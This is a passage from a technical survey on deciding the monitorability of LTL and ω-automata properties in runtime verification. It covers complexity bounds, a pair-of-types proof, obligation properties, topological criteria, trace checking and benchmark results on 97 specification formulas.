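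The level is 1 for G ¬bad, because bad eventually occurs in almost every random run. It is 0 for GF b, and 1/2 for a ∧ XGF b, where a verdict is possible only if the first letter lacks a.

The remaining step is to test whether the bounding level is 1. Only violating runs have bad prefixes, and only satisfying runs have good ones. The level is therefore 1 exactly when the violating runs without a bad prefix have probability 0 and so do the satisfying runs without a good prefix. The first condition holds exactly when the property has probability 1, is a safety property or is an almost-safety property. All three can be tested in PSPACE. The second condition is the first one applied to ¬φ, which is only one symbol longer than φ, so running the tests on φ and then on ¬φ decides monitorability in polynomial space.

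Faran and Kupferman point out that one can classify properties by bounding level using their safety and co-safety classes. Their introduction describes this in terms of "determined" prefixes and does not mention monitorability, which may be why researchers in monitoring have not noticed the connection.

### A direct proof with pairs of nodes

The tableau of the previous section, read backwards, gives the same bound without probabilities. Every infinite run belongs to exactly one satisfiable node, which we call the run's type. A formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ types.

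If we put a letter a in front of a run of type q, the type of the new run depends only on a and q, as the previous section showed. We write a·q for this type, and v·q for the type we get by putting the letters of a finite word v in front one at a time, starting with the last. When a continuation of type q follows the prefix v, the whole run satisfies φ exactly when v·q contains φ. So v is good if v·q contains φ for every type q, and bad if v·q contains φ for no type q.

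Two types q and r are equivalent if, for every finite word x, φ is in both x·q and x·r or in neither. So whatever came earlier in a run, replacing q with r doesn't change whether the whole run satisfies φ. If q and r are equivalent, so are a·q and a·r for every letter a, because putting x in front of a·q and a·r is the same as putting xa in front of q and r.

φ is monitorable if and only if, for every two types q and r, some finite word v makes v·q and v·r equivalent.

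Suppose φ is monitorable, and let w be the word from the 2015 note such that xw is good or bad for every x. Then, for each x, φ is in x·(w·q) either for every type q or for none. All the types w·q are therefore equivalent, so the single word w works for every pair.

For the converse, suppose every pair has such a word. Start with all the types, choose two that are not equivalent, and put in front of every type a word that makes those two equivalent. Types that were already equivalent stay equivalent, so the number of equivalence classes among the resulting types falls by at least one. Repeat this, placing each new word in front of the previous ones, until all the resulting types are equivalent, and let w be the complete word. For any prefix u, φ is then in u·(w·q) for every type q or for none, so uw is good or bad. Every prefix therefore has a continuation that produces a verdict, so φ is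 monitorable.

The criterion fails immediately for GF b because putting a finite word in front of a run does not change whether b holds infinitely often. A type that contains GF b and one that contains its negation therefore never become equivalent.

The formula G ¬c ∧ GF b shows why the criterion requires equivalent types rather than identical ones. After we put {c} in front of any two types, the resulting types may still differ on GF b, but c has now occurred, so the whole formula is false whatever came earlier. The resulting types are therefore equivalent, and the formula is monitorable. This is the first section's example of a property that becomes monitorable when we add a forbidden letter.

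### Why pairs need so little memory

The criterion leads to the following nondeterministic procedure:

1. Go through all pairs of types (q, r), one after another.
2. Guess a word letter by letter, from its last letter to its first, and replace the current pair (q, r) by (a·q, a·r) for each letter a.
3. At some point, stop and test whether the two current types are equivalent. If they are not, this attempt fails.
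4. After the last pair, answer "monitorable".

The equivalence test checks whether any word leads from the current pair to one in which exactly one of the two types contains φ. A type takes n bits and a pair takes 2n, so there are at most 4ⁿ pairs. The halving method from the section on Büchi automata can do this check with 2n levels of recursion that store three pairs each, for a total of 12n² bits. The procedure also needs memory for a few pairs and a step counter, plus polynomial memory to test whether a node is satisfiable. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can do the same in polynomial memory.

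For n = 20, the recursion uses 4,800 bits of memory, or 600 bytes. The previous section's search over sets of nodes needs about 400 gigabytes for a formula of this size.

An algorithm can also store the pairs in a table and use backward search to mark first the pairs that are not equivalent, then those with a path to an equivalent pair. This uses exponential memory but takes time roughly proportional to 4ⁿ · |Σ|, so the problem is in EXPTIME. For n = 10 there are about a million pairs.

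Bauer's failed procedure also tracked two nodes at a time, but it searched forwards, where one prefix can lead to many nodes. In the backward direction, each letter leads from a type to exactly one type, so tracking only two types loses no information. The pair also has a different purpose here. It represents two possible futures of the same run, and the search looks for a finite word that makes the choice between them irrelevant.

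The same method does not work for liveness. A bad prefix u has to make φ false for every possible future, so u·q must lack φ for all types q. We cannot build such a word by treating the types one at a time, because a word that makes φ false for one type may stop doing so when we prepend letters to deal with the next. Equivalence, once reached, is preserved when we prepend letters. This difference explains how monitorability can be easier than liveness although its definition has more quantifiers. There is also no polynomial-time translation from LTL liveness to LTL monitorability, since it would put an EXPSPACE-complete problem in PSPACE.

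### How the nine cases compare

The table gives the complexity of deciding each kind of property for the three kinds of input. NLOGSPACE is the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with memory logarithmic in the input length. Every problem in this class can be solved in polynomial time.

| Property | DBA | NBA | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | NLOGSPACE-complete (Faran and Kupferman) | PSPACE-complete (Kupferman and Vardi) | PSPACE-complete (Kupferman and Vardi) |
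| Liveness | linear time, by checking that every reachable state of the completed automaton can reach an accepting cycle (criterion in Diekert and colleagues) | PSPACE-complete (Diekert and colleagues) | EXPSPACE-complete (Kupferman and Vardi; Diekert and colleagues) |
| Monitorability | polynomial time (Bauer) | PSPACE-complete (Diekert and colleagues) | published bounds: PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE (Diekert and colleagues); PSPACE-complete by the pair argument above |

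If the last entry is correct, liveness is the only one of the three for which LTL's conciseness makes the problem harder than it is for NBAs. Bauer's 2010 theorem would then be true after all, though not for the reasons given in its proof.

Some later work has relied on that proof. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) studies HyperLTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over runs. A HyperLTL formula can require, for example, that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. The paper states that monitorability is PSPACE-complete for HyperLTL formulas whose quantifiers are all universal or all existential, and it obtains the upper bound by slightly modifying Bauer's algorithm. A correct bound for LTL does not automatically repair this result, because the proof uses the algorithm itself and not just the bound. Someone would have to rework the proof with a sound search.

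For properties with real-time deadlines, Grosen and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable when the input is a nondeterministic timed Büchi automaton. They do not settle whether it becomes decidable when the input also includes an automaton for the negated property, and this question remains open. Formulas of Metric Interval Temporal Logic, a timed relative of LTL, naturally provide both automata, since one can negate the formula and translate both versions. The pair argument does not settle this case because it requires finitely many types, and the future of a timed run can also depend on exactly how much time has passed since earlier events.

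## Which properties can be settled without the full search?

Engineers can often tell from the form of a formula, or with one or two satisfiability tests, whether the property is monitorable. Each rule below settles the question for only some properties.

### Combining monitorable properties

If two properties L and M are monitorable, so are their complements, their union and their intersection. The complement of L is monitorable because its good prefixes are the bad prefixes of L, and vice versa. For the union and intersection, let u be any finite word. Some continuation r makes ur a good or bad prefix of L, and some further continuation t makes urt a good or bad prefix of M. Extending a good or bad prefix doesn't change its verdict, so urt is also a good or bad prefix of L. Runs that begin with urt are therefore either all in L or all outside it, and the same is true of M and of any Boolean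 combination of the two.

*Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) proves closure this way, and its proof also covers systems known in advance to produce only certain runs. Bauer proved the case without this restriction in 2010.

A specification is usually a conjunction of many requirements. If each requirement is monitorable, so is the conjunction, and it needs no separate check. The previous section's table of pairs has up to 4ⁿ entries for a formula with n subformulas. For ten requirements with five subformulas each, ten separate tables have up to about 10,000 entries in total, while a single table for the conjunction could have more than 10³⁰.

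An infinite combination of monitorable properties may not be monitorable. For example, FG b is the union of the properties XⁿG b for n = 0, 1, 2, …, each of which requires b at every step from step n on. Each XⁿG b is a safety property and therefore monitorable, but FG b is not monitorable. Diekert and Leucker (2014) proved in *Topology, monitorable properties and runtime verification* that a property is still monitorable if it is both a countable union and a countable intersection of monitorable properties. Since FG b is such a union but is not monitorable, it cannot be a countable intersection of monitorable properties.

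### Obligation properties

The first section gave Bollig's proof that safety properties are monitorable. Co-safety properties are the complements of safety properties, so they are monitorable too. Monitorable properties are closed under "and", "or" and "not", so every finite combination of safety and co-safety properties using these operations is also monitorable. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli called these combinations obligation properties. F p ∨ G r, the first section's example of a property that is neither safety nor co-safety, is an obligation property.

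One can often tell from a formula's syntax that it defines an obligation property. Let ψ R χ ("release") stand for ¬(¬ψ U ¬χ), and suppose all negations have been moved inward until they apply only to propositions. If the only temporal operators are then X, F and U, the formula defines a co-safety property. Each F or U needs just one later step to fulfil it, so finitely many steps are enough to make the formula true. If the only temporal operators are X, G and R, the formula's negation can be put in the first form, so the formula defines a safety property. Any Boolean combination of these two kinds of formula defines an obligation property and is therefore monitorable.

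G(request → X answer) passes this test, but G(request → F answer) fails because it has an F inside a G. Failing is not conclusive, since G(a ∧ F a) also has an F inside a G but is equivalent to G a, which passes.

Deterministic automata give a second proof that obligation properties are monitorable. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of states that can all reach one another. It follows from a theorem by Ludwig Staiger, which Diekert and colleagues cite, that every ω-regular obligation property has a DBA in which each component contains only accepting states or only non-accepting ones. Once this automaton is completed, every state can reach a component that no transition leaves. If that component's states are accepting, the automaton accepts every continuation from there, and otherwise it accepts none. Every finite word therefore has a continuation that produces a verdict.

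### Monitorable properties outside the class

Bauer reports that Yliès Falcone, Jean-Claude Fernandez and Laurent Mounier first concluded that every monitorable property is an obligation property, but later corrected this. The formula G ¬c ∧ GF b from the previous section is monitorable but is not an obligation property.

The formula is not an obligation property. If it were, it would be a Boolean combination of some number k of safety properties, since co-safety properties are complements of safety properties. Whether a run satisfies the formula would then depend only on which of the k safety properties the run violates.

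Let the system produce {b} at every step. This run satisfies the formula, and after finitely many steps it has produced a bad prefix for every safety property it violates. If the system now switches to ∅ forever, the run violates the formula, so the set of violated safety properties must be different. Bad prefixes are permanent, so the set must have grown. Once the run has also produced bad prefixes for the newly violated properties, the system can switch back to {b}, and the set must grow again. After k + 1 switches, the set would contain more than k properties, which is impossible.

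The same formula shows a limit of the closure rule, because a property with a non-monitorable part can still be monitorable. GF b is non-monitorable, but its conjunction with G ¬c is monitorable, although only the unrelated event c can trigger the verdict. Henzinger and Saraç give a similar example, G ¬a ∧ FG c.

In one common case, a non-monitorable conjunct makes the whole conjunction non-monitorable. Suppose φ is non-monitorable, ψ has a good prefix, and the two formulas share no propositions. We can take an ugly prefix of φ and a good prefix of ψ, extend the shorter one to the length of the other, and combine them step by step into one word. After this word, ψ is certainly true and no finite continuation can settle φ, so none can settle φ ∧ ψ. For example, G(request → F answer) ∧ F done is non-monitorable. The argument does not apply to G ¬c ∧ GF b, because G ¬c has no good prefix.

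### Properties that never get a verdict

Bauer states as a general rule that a live property without a good prefix is non-monitorable. The rule holds because every finite word is ugly for such a property. Applying it to an arbitrary LTL formula requires deciding whether the formula is live, which takes exponential memory, but some patterns don't need this test.

One pattern is GF ψ, where ψ has no temporal operators and is neither always true nor always false. At least one letter satisfies ψ and at least one does not, so the first section's argument for GF b applies to GF ψ and also to FG ψ.

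If ψ contains temporal operators, GF ψ may be unsatisfiable even though ψ is satisfiable, as with ¬p ∧ XGp, the counterexample to Bauer's hardness proof, so we should test GF ψ itself. If ψ uses only future operators, changing a finite prefix of a run never changes whether the run satisfies GF ψ, so the property has a single residual. It is therefore monitorable only if every run satisfies it or none does, which we can check by testing GF ψ and its negation for satisfiability.

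This extends to every Boolean combination of GF and FG formulas. For example, the fairness condition GF request → GF answer requires infinitely many answers if there are infinitely many requests. Some runs satisfy it and others violate it, so it is non-monitorable.

### The topological test

Diekert and Leucker characterised monitorability using topology, in which two runs are close if they agree on a long prefix. Diekert and colleagues define the distance between two runs as 1/n if they first differ at the n-th letter.

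A set of runs is open if every run in it has a finite prefix whose infinite continuations all belong to the set. The open sets are exactly the co-safety properties, and their complements, the closed sets, are the safety properties. A set is nowhere dense if every finite word u has a continuation v such that no run beginning with uv belongs to the set.

A property is monitorable if and only if its boundary, the set of runs with neither a good nor a bad prefix, is nowhere dense. This follows from the first section's observation that the ugly prefixes are exactly the finite words whose infinite continuations all lie in the boundary. If u is not ugly, some run beginning with u has a good or bad prefix, and every run that shares that prefix lies outside the boundary.

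| Property | Boundary | Nowhere dense? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬bad | all runs without bad | yes, {bad} leads out of it |
| F done | all runs without done | yes, {done} leads out of it |
| GF b | all runs | no |
| a ∧ XGF b | all runs that begin with a | no, it contains every continuation of {a} |
| G ¬c ∧ GF b | all runs without c | yes, {c} leads out of it |

The test makes the structure of monitorable properties easier to see, though it has not led to a faster algorithm. In *The Complexity of Being Monitorable*, Camerlo and Dagnino (2026) derive from the test that every monitorable property is the union of an open set and a nowhere dense set. The open set contains the runs with a good prefix, so a monitor eventually confirms them. The nowhere dense set contains the satisfying runs in the boundary, on which the monitor outputs ? forever. The nowhere dense set is empty for F done, and the open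 set is empty for G ¬bad.

Camerlo and Dagnino also point out that every subset of a nowhere dense set is monitorable. We could therefore replace GF b in the last row by any property at all, even one that no automaton recognises, and the conjunction with G ¬c would still satisfy the definition. Monitorability thus places no limit on how complicated a property can be. (The "complexity" in the paper's title is a topological measure of the family of all monitorable sets, so the paper gives no bounds on time or memory.)

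### One word that forces a verdict

The first section described a result by Diekert and colleagues that if a property has a monitor with n states, a single word of length at most (n − 1)² produces a verdict after every prefix. A small example shows how to find such a word.

The formula ¬request U (request ∧ X answer) requires that a request eventually comes and that the first one gets an answer at the next step. Its monitor has four states: "idle", "pending", ⊤ and ⊥. "Idle" loops on letters without request and moves to "pending" on letters with request. From "pending", letters with answer lead to ⊤ and all others lead to ⊥.

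We begin with "pending", from which the letter {answer} leads to ⊤. From "idle", the same letter leads back to "idle", so we have to append a word that leads from "idle" to a verdict. One such word is {request}∅, which gives {answer}{request}∅ in total:

| Letters read so far | Starting from "idle" | Starting from "pending" |
|---|---|---|
| none | idle | pending |
| {answer} | idle | ⊤ |
| {answer}{request} | pending | ⊤ |
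| {answer}{request}∅ | ⊥ | ⊤ |

Every prefix leaves the monitor in one of its four states, so these three letters always produce a verdict if there isn't one already. The prefix determines which verdict. The construction does not always find the shortest word. Here, the two-letter word {request}∅ also works because it leads from both undecided states to ⊥.

If the monitor has m undecided states, the construction appends at most m words of at most m letters each, so m² letters are enough. The monitor of a monitorable property has at least one verdict state among its n states, so m is at most n − 1 and the bound is (n − 1)².

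Diekert and colleagues note that this bound is not optimal for larger monitors. We can improve it by always continuing from the undecided state closest to a verdict. Suppose that, after reading the word built so far from each of the m undecided states, k different undecided states remain. The shortest path from the closest of these k states to a verdict passes only through the other m − k undecided states, so it has at most m − k + 1 letters. Since k starts at m and falls each time we append such a path, the total is at most 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2. For m = 10, that is 55 letters instead of 100.

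### Testing a guessed word

A guess at such a word can prove an LTL formula monitorable without a monitor. For each proposition p in φ, introduce a copy p′, and let φ′ be φ with every proposition replaced by its copy. Let "same" be the formula that every proposition currently has the same truth value as its copy, and let W be the formula that both the originals and the copies spell out the guessed word w from the current step on. Now test whether

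φ ∧ ¬φ′ ∧ (same U W)

is satisfiable. A run that satisfies this formula describes two ordinary runs, one given by the originals and the other by the copies. They share a prefix x, both continue with w, and only the first satisfies φ, so xw is neither good nor bad. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is no such x, so w always produces a verdict and φ is monitorable. If it is satisfiable, this particular w fails, but another may work.

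The test is even simpler if w leads to the same verdict after every prefix. Let V be the formula that the originals spell out w from the current step on. If φ ∧ F V is unsatisfiable, any run that contains w violates φ, and if ¬φ ∧ F V is unsatisfiable, any run that contains w satisfies φ. Either condition makes the property monitorable, and Diekert and colleagues point out that standard string-matching algorithms can then build, in linear time, a small monitor that only looks for w. For G ¬c ∧ GF b, the one-letter word {c} passes the first test. The property "the first letter is a" has no such word, although any single letter settles its verdict.

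Guessing works best when a short word is enough, but some formulas may need a very long one. For a formula with n subformulas, the word w in the previous section's pair argument consists of fewer than 2ⁿ pieces, each with fewer than 4ⁿ letters, so every monitorable formula has a word of fewer than 8ⁿ letters that works. For n = 10, this bound is about a billion letters. The bound based on monitor size is far weaker, because the monitor can have doubly exponentially many states.

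### Evaluating the trace instead of building a monitor

For some safety and co-safety formulas we can avoid building the monitor as well. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, show when a program can get the verdict by evaluating the formula directly on the trace, the finite word observed so far. After moving negations inward, the program treats the end of the trace pessimistically:

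- Xψ is true only if the trace has a next step and ψ is true there.
- ψ U χ is true only if χ becomes true before the trace ends and ψ is true until then.
- ψ R χ is true only if χ stays true up to and including a step at which ψ is also true.
- Gψ is never true, because more steps could always follow.

A trace is informative for a formula if the formula is true on it under these rules. Every informative trace is a good prefix, but the converse is false. For example, F(p ∧ (Xq ∨ X¬q)) is equivalent to F p, since q must either hold or fail at the next step. The one-letter trace {p} is a good prefix for both formulas, but it is informative only for F p, because the trace has no next step at which to evaluate q.

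A co-safety formula is intentionally co-safe if all its good prefixes are informative. A safety formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative for its negation. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced intentional safety in 2001, and Brunello and colleagues extend it to co-safety. The name reflects the idea that the person writing such a formula wrote what they meant, without redundant parts such as Xq ∨ X¬q.

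Whether a formula is intentionally co-safe depends on how it is written, while monitorability depends only on which runs satisfy it. F p is intentionally co-safe and its longer equivalent is not, but both define the same monitorable property.

For intentionally safe and co-safe formulas, direct evaluation gives exactly the same verdicts as the monitor, in time proportional to trace length times formula length. For a trace of 1,000 steps and a formula of 20 symbols, this is about 20,000 operations, whereas the monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Once built, however, the monitor needs only one transition per step, while evaluating the whole trace again after each of the 1,000 steps would take about ten million operations in total.

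In *Interpretable Early Failure Detection via Machine Learning and Trace Checking-Based Monitoring* (2025), Brunello, Geatti and colleagues use direct evaluation on graphics processors to learn formulas that detect failures early. They report a 2–10% improvement over earlier methods on key performance metrics, but this figure measures the whole framework, not just the evaluation step.

A monitor can also avoid an automaton by rewriting the formula after each letter into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) analyses this method for finite traces. The rewritten formula can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the monitor has to run satisfiability tests on it. For safety and co-safety formulas, the monitor can skip one of these tests. For example, a trace that violates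 a safety formula cannot satisfy it later, so the monitor need not check whether the violation is temporary.

### Recognising intentionally safe and co-safe formulas

Direct evaluation can miss or delay a verdict if the formula is not intentionally safe or co-safe, so a user has to check first whether it is. For LTL in general, the best upper bound that Brunello and colleagues cite for this check is EXPSPACE, from the 2001 paper by Kupferman and Vardi. Brunello and colleagues prove a PSPACE bound for formulas of the form Fψ or Gψ in which ψ refers only to the present and the past, with operators such as Y (at the previous step) and S (since). Every co-safety property that LTL can express can be written in the form Fψ, and every such safety property in the form Gψ, but the rewritten formula may be much longer than the original.

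Restricting ψ to past operators saves memory because the letters read so far determine whether ψ is true now. A deterministic automaton only has to record which subformulas of ψ are true at the current step, and it can update this record from the next letter. For example, Yχ is true at the new step exactly when χ was true at the previous one. A state therefore takes about n bits for a formula with n subformulas. With future operators, a deterministic automaton may need doubly exponentially many states, so storing a single state can take exponentially many bits.

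A trace is informative for Fψ exactly when ψ has been true at some step. Fψ is therefore not intentionally co-safe if the automaton can reach a state where ψ has never been true but every infinite continuation eventually makes it true. From such a state, every path to a cycle makes ψ true either before the cycle or on it. The algorithm generates states as needed and searches for these paths and cycles in polynomial memory, much as the satisfiability test searches for accepting cycles. Gψ is intentionally safe exactly when F¬ψ is intentionally co-safe, so the same algorithm covers both forms.

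F(Yp) fails the test. After the trace {p}, Yp has not yet been true, but it will be true at the next step whatever the next letter is. The trace is therefore a good prefix that is not informative, and direct evaluation gives the verdict one step late. This cannot happen on finite traces, which may end at any time, because a good prefix must satisfy the formula even if nothing follows. Brunello and colleagues prove that all formulas of these two forms are intentionally co-safe or safe on finite traces, so no check is necessary.

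The pseudocode in the AAAI version of the paper needs correcting before use. It searches only for cycles through a state other than the one being examined, and it treats one failed guess as proof that no cycle exists. For F(Yp), it can miss the initial state's loop on ∅ and wrongly classify the trace ∅ as a good prefix. The PSPACE bound still holds, because the paper's text states the condition correctly and a deterministic search can test it in polynomial memory.

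## How long does the check take in practice?

Existing tools decide monitorability in a fraction of a second for requirements that engineers have written for real systems. The worst case is doubly exponential, but the formulas in the published experiments are far from it. Almost all of the evidence comes from one collection of 97 short formulas, so it tells us little about long or unusual ones.

### Ninety-seven formulas from real specifications

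In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a survey of the patterns that engineers use in specifications, such as "P never happens" or "P always leads to Q". When Bauer and colleagues tested their monitor generator, LTL3 tools, the online version of the survey held 447 specifications. Of these, 108 were labelled LTL, and 97 of those were well-formed formulas. LTL3 tools uses an existing program, LTL2BA, to translate a formula and its negation into nondeterministic Büchi automata (NBAs), then builds the monitor from the two NBAs as described earlier.

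The appendix lists every formula with the sizes of its automata. This table shows some of the more extreme cases, with one ordinary response property for comparison. Formula size is the number of nodes in the syntax tree, and the other columns give the number of states.

| Formula | Formula size | NBA for φ | NBA for ¬φ | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chain of responses to three events in a queue | 24 | 44 | 9 | 1 |
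| chain of responses to event registrations | 26 | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| notification of a registered client before it unregisters | 19 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| (p ∧ Xq) ∨ (q ∧ Xp) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| G(p → F q) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

No monitor in the appendix has more than six states. For 43 of the formulas, the monitor is a single state that always outputs ?, so every finite word is an ugly prefix. The other 54 monitors have no ?-trap. The collection therefore contains no formula like a ∧ XGF b, for which a verdict is possible at first but may become impossible later.

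The share of non-monitorable formulas is high because engineers often require a response without setting a deadline. In the appendix, 31 of the 43 are labeled "response" or "response chain", and most of these resemble G(request → F answer) from the first section.

The number of propositions affects the size of a monitor more than the number of states does. Bauer and colleagues store a separate transition for every letter, and each extra proposition doubles the number of letters. Only four of the 54 monitors have more than 100 states and transitions in total. These four have three to five states each, but their formulas use six or seven propositions, which gives 64 or 128 transitions per state. A tool can avoid this growth by labelling transitions with conditions such as "not b", which covers half of all letters.

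### Which stage costs the most

The check has several stages, and in theory two of them can increase the size exponentially.

| Stage | Worst case | Largest case in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Translate φ and ¬φ into NBAs | exponential in the length of φ | 53 states for the pair |
| Find and remove dead states | linear time in the size of the NBAs | 53 states to examine |
| Subset construction and product | exponential in the number of NBA states | size before minimisation not listed |
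| Minimise the monitor | slightly more than linear time in the size of the product | 6 states remain |
| Search for a ?-trap | linear time in the size of the monitor | 6 states to search |

A formula with ten subformulas can lead to an NBA with about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. That automaton has 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states, a 309-digit number. For the 44-state automaton in the first table, the subset construction could produce 2⁴⁴ sets, or about 18 trillion. The product with the 9-state automaton could have 2⁵³ states, but only one is left after minimisation.

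None of the published experiments times the stages separately. Translation produces the largest output, judging by the recorded sizes. For each of the 54 formulas whose monitor can give a verdict, the two NBAs together have more states than the monitor. But the sizes of the subset automata before minimisation are missing, so the subset construction may have taken longer than the translation. The final search cannot have added much time, since it covered only a handful of states.

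All the experiments described here start from formulas, so they do not measure how long it takes to complement an NBA. With the method from the section on Büchi automata, the complement of an NBA with ten states can have up to 2¹⁰ · 22¹⁰, or about 3 · 10¹⁶, states.

### Running times

Bauer and colleagues give sizes but no running times. Two later experiments measured running times on the same 97 formulas. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-Valued Monitorability of ω-Regular Languages*, present Monic, a tool built specifically to decide monitorability. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* compares LTL3 tools with rLTL-mon, a monitor generator for the robust variant of LTL.

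| Tool | Task | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monic | decide monitorability of all 97 formulas | laptop, Intel Core i7-6500U at 2.5 GHz, 4 GB of memory | 0.07 seconds in total |
| LTL3 tools | build monitors for 54 formulas | virtual machine, Intel Core i5-6600 at 3.3 GHz, 4 GB of memory | about 0.1 seconds per formula |
| rLTL-mon | build robust monitors for the same 54 | same virtual machine | about 2.6 seconds per formula |

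Monic took 0.07 seconds and 20 megabytes of memory to check the 97 formulas, and 0.03 seconds and 16 megabytes to check another six. A large part of the 0.07 seconds was therefore probably spent starting the program. If the two sets are about equally hard, each additional formula took roughly half a millisecond.

Monic and LTL3 tools build a monitor by the same method, but they ran on different machines, and LTL3 tools pass their data between separate programs, so the gap between them is not a fair measure of the algorithms. Start-up time also affects the comparison with rLTL-mon, a Java program. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* attributes part of the difference to restarting the Java virtual machine for every formula. No construction in that experiment took more than 600 seconds.

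More recent work has not produced a harder standard benchmark for monitorability. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) times monitor generation on random LTL formulas with different numbers of operators. This is a better way to see how the time grows, but it measures only the time to build a monitor and does not check whether the formula is monitorable. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites the old count of 43 formulas out of 97 to show how often ordinary monitors are useless.

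### The formula on which the tools disagree

The number of non-monitorable formulas should be 42, because Monic classifies 55 formulas as monitorable, one more than LTL3 tools. The 2011 paper by Bauer and colleagues gives 43 non-monitorable formulas in one place and 44 in another, but its appendix lists 43. The disputed formula allows a lift to be at the floor at most twice between a call and the next opening of the doors.

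We can check by hand that Monic is right. Consider the six-letter word

{call, atfloor} ∅ {atfloor} ∅ {atfloor} {open}.

In this word, the lift is at the floor three separate times between the call and the opening of the doors, so any run that contains the word violates the property. Appending the word to any finite prefix therefore produces a bad prefix, which makes the property monitorable. This is an example of the proof described in the previous section, where one guessed word shows that a property is monitorable without the need for a monitor.

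Chen and colleagues attribute the earlier error to manual inspection of the monitors. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2011 appendix already lists a one-state monitor for this formula, and the correct monitor has eight states. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* also reports 43 one-state monitors after running LTL3 tools again. So the mistake must have come from the tool or from how the formula was entered. With the correction, the largest monitor in the benchmark has eight states instead of six.

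Small errors in a formula can change the answer too. One formula in the appendix has the form

G ¬m ∨ F(m ∧ F w),

where m and w stand for two events in a mail program. It is monitorable, because appending {m, w} to any finite word makes it true for good. Three formulas look almost the same but have an unmatched closing bracket. Their listed monitors fit the reading

G(¬m ∨ F(m ∧ F w)),

which requires every m to be followed by a further response. This version is non-monitorable. After any finite word, {m, w} forever satisfies it, and a single {m} followed by ∅ forever violates it.

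### Which verdicts are still possible

Monic also reports which verdicts a monitor could give. Chen and colleagues call a monitorable property positively monitorable if it has good prefixes but no bad ones (F p), negatively monitorable if it has bad prefixes but no good ones (G p), and neutrally monitorable if it has both (p U q).

| Class | Monic | LTL3 tools, from the verdict states in the appendix |
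|---|---|---|
| Positively monitorable | 6 | 6 |
| Negatively monitorable | 40 | 39 |
| Neutrally monitorable | 9 | 9 |
| Non-monitorable | 42 | 43 |

The finer classification can reveal a mistake that a yes-or-no test misses. Suppose a component that registers at the start must receive a notification before it unregisters. With r, n and u for the three events, the formula is r → (¬u U n), which is neutrally monitorable. If someone mistakenly puts a G in front, the formula is still monitorable, but only negatively. A developer who expected the monitor to be able to confirm success would notice the difference.

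To compute the extra information, Monic takes each monitor state that outputs ? and searches for paths from it to ⊤ and to ⊥. This takes polynomial time in the size of the monitor, so building the monitor is still the slow part.

The same labels can save memory at runtime. Many monitoring tools create a separate copy of the monitor for each combination of objects. If a specification relates components to events, then 1,000 components and 1,000 events can require a million copies. A program can delete a copy as soon as it can reach no further verdict, even if the property as a whole is non-monitorable.

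Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the formula GF r ∨ (¬n → X¬b). If n holds at the first step or b fails at the second, the formula is true whatever happens later. Otherwise its truth depends on GF r, and the monitor can never reach a verdict. Every copy of this monitor can therefore be deleted after at most two steps. If the developer has only written code to handle violations, no copy is needed, because the formula has no bad prefix.

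### The robust LTL experiment

Robust LTL (rLTL) distinguishes degrees of violation. For the requirement that s always holds, it considers four conditions of decreasing strength: G s, FG s, GF s and F s. A drone that is unstable during take-off and stable afterwards violates the first condition but can satisfy the other three. An rLTL monitor gives a separate verdict of true, false or ? for each condition.

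On the 97 formulas, *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* reports that 54 are monitorable in LTL and all 97 in rLTL. The monitors stay small in both cases:

| States | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL monitors | 43 | 20 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rLTL monitors | 0 | 39 | 10 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

For the 54 formulas that are monitorable in both logics, the rLTL monitors are on average about 1.5 times as large as the LTL monitors. For 76 of the 97 formulas, the rLTL monitor has more distinct outputs than the LTL monitor, so it distinguishes more situations.

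The increase from 54 to 97 overstates the improvement because the two counts use different standards. An rLTL formula counts as non-monitorable only if some finite word leaves all four verdicts at ? forever. Of the four conditions for GF b, the first three are equivalent to GF b itself, and the fourth is F b. Once b has occurred, the monitor can report that F b is true, so the formula counts as monitorable even though the monitor never determines whether b occurs infinitely often.

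In rLTL, unlike in LTL, a property can be monitorable when its negation is not. GF b is monitorable in rLTL, but its negation has the same meaning at all four levels, so all four verdicts stay at ? forever. Switching to rLTL lets a monitor report more, but it still cannot answer the original LTL question.

### The algorithm of Havelund and Peled

Havelund and Peled (2023), in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, describe a version of the check that uses two separate automata until the last step:

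1. Translate ¬φ into an NBA, remove its dead states and apply the subset construction. Reaching the empty set means that φ is true for good.
2. Search backwards from the empty set and merge all states that cannot reach it into one state, "no ⊤". Once the automaton is there, φ can no longer be confirmed.
3. Do the same with φ in place of ¬φ, which gives a state "no ⊥".
4. Build the product of the two automata. The formula is non-monitorable if and only if the pair ("no ⊤", "no ⊥") is reachable.

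If the product contains only that pair, monitoring can't provide any information. By Monic's count, this is true of 42 of the 97 formulas.

The product is necessary because testing each automaton separately would repeat the mistake in the proceedings version of the timed test by Grosen and colleagues. Havelund and Peled warn against separate tests. The earlier property "the first letter is a" shows the problem, but their example does not, because it contains the condition G ¬(p ∧ r). The letter {p, r} can therefore violate the formula at any time, so "no ⊥" is never reachable before a violation.

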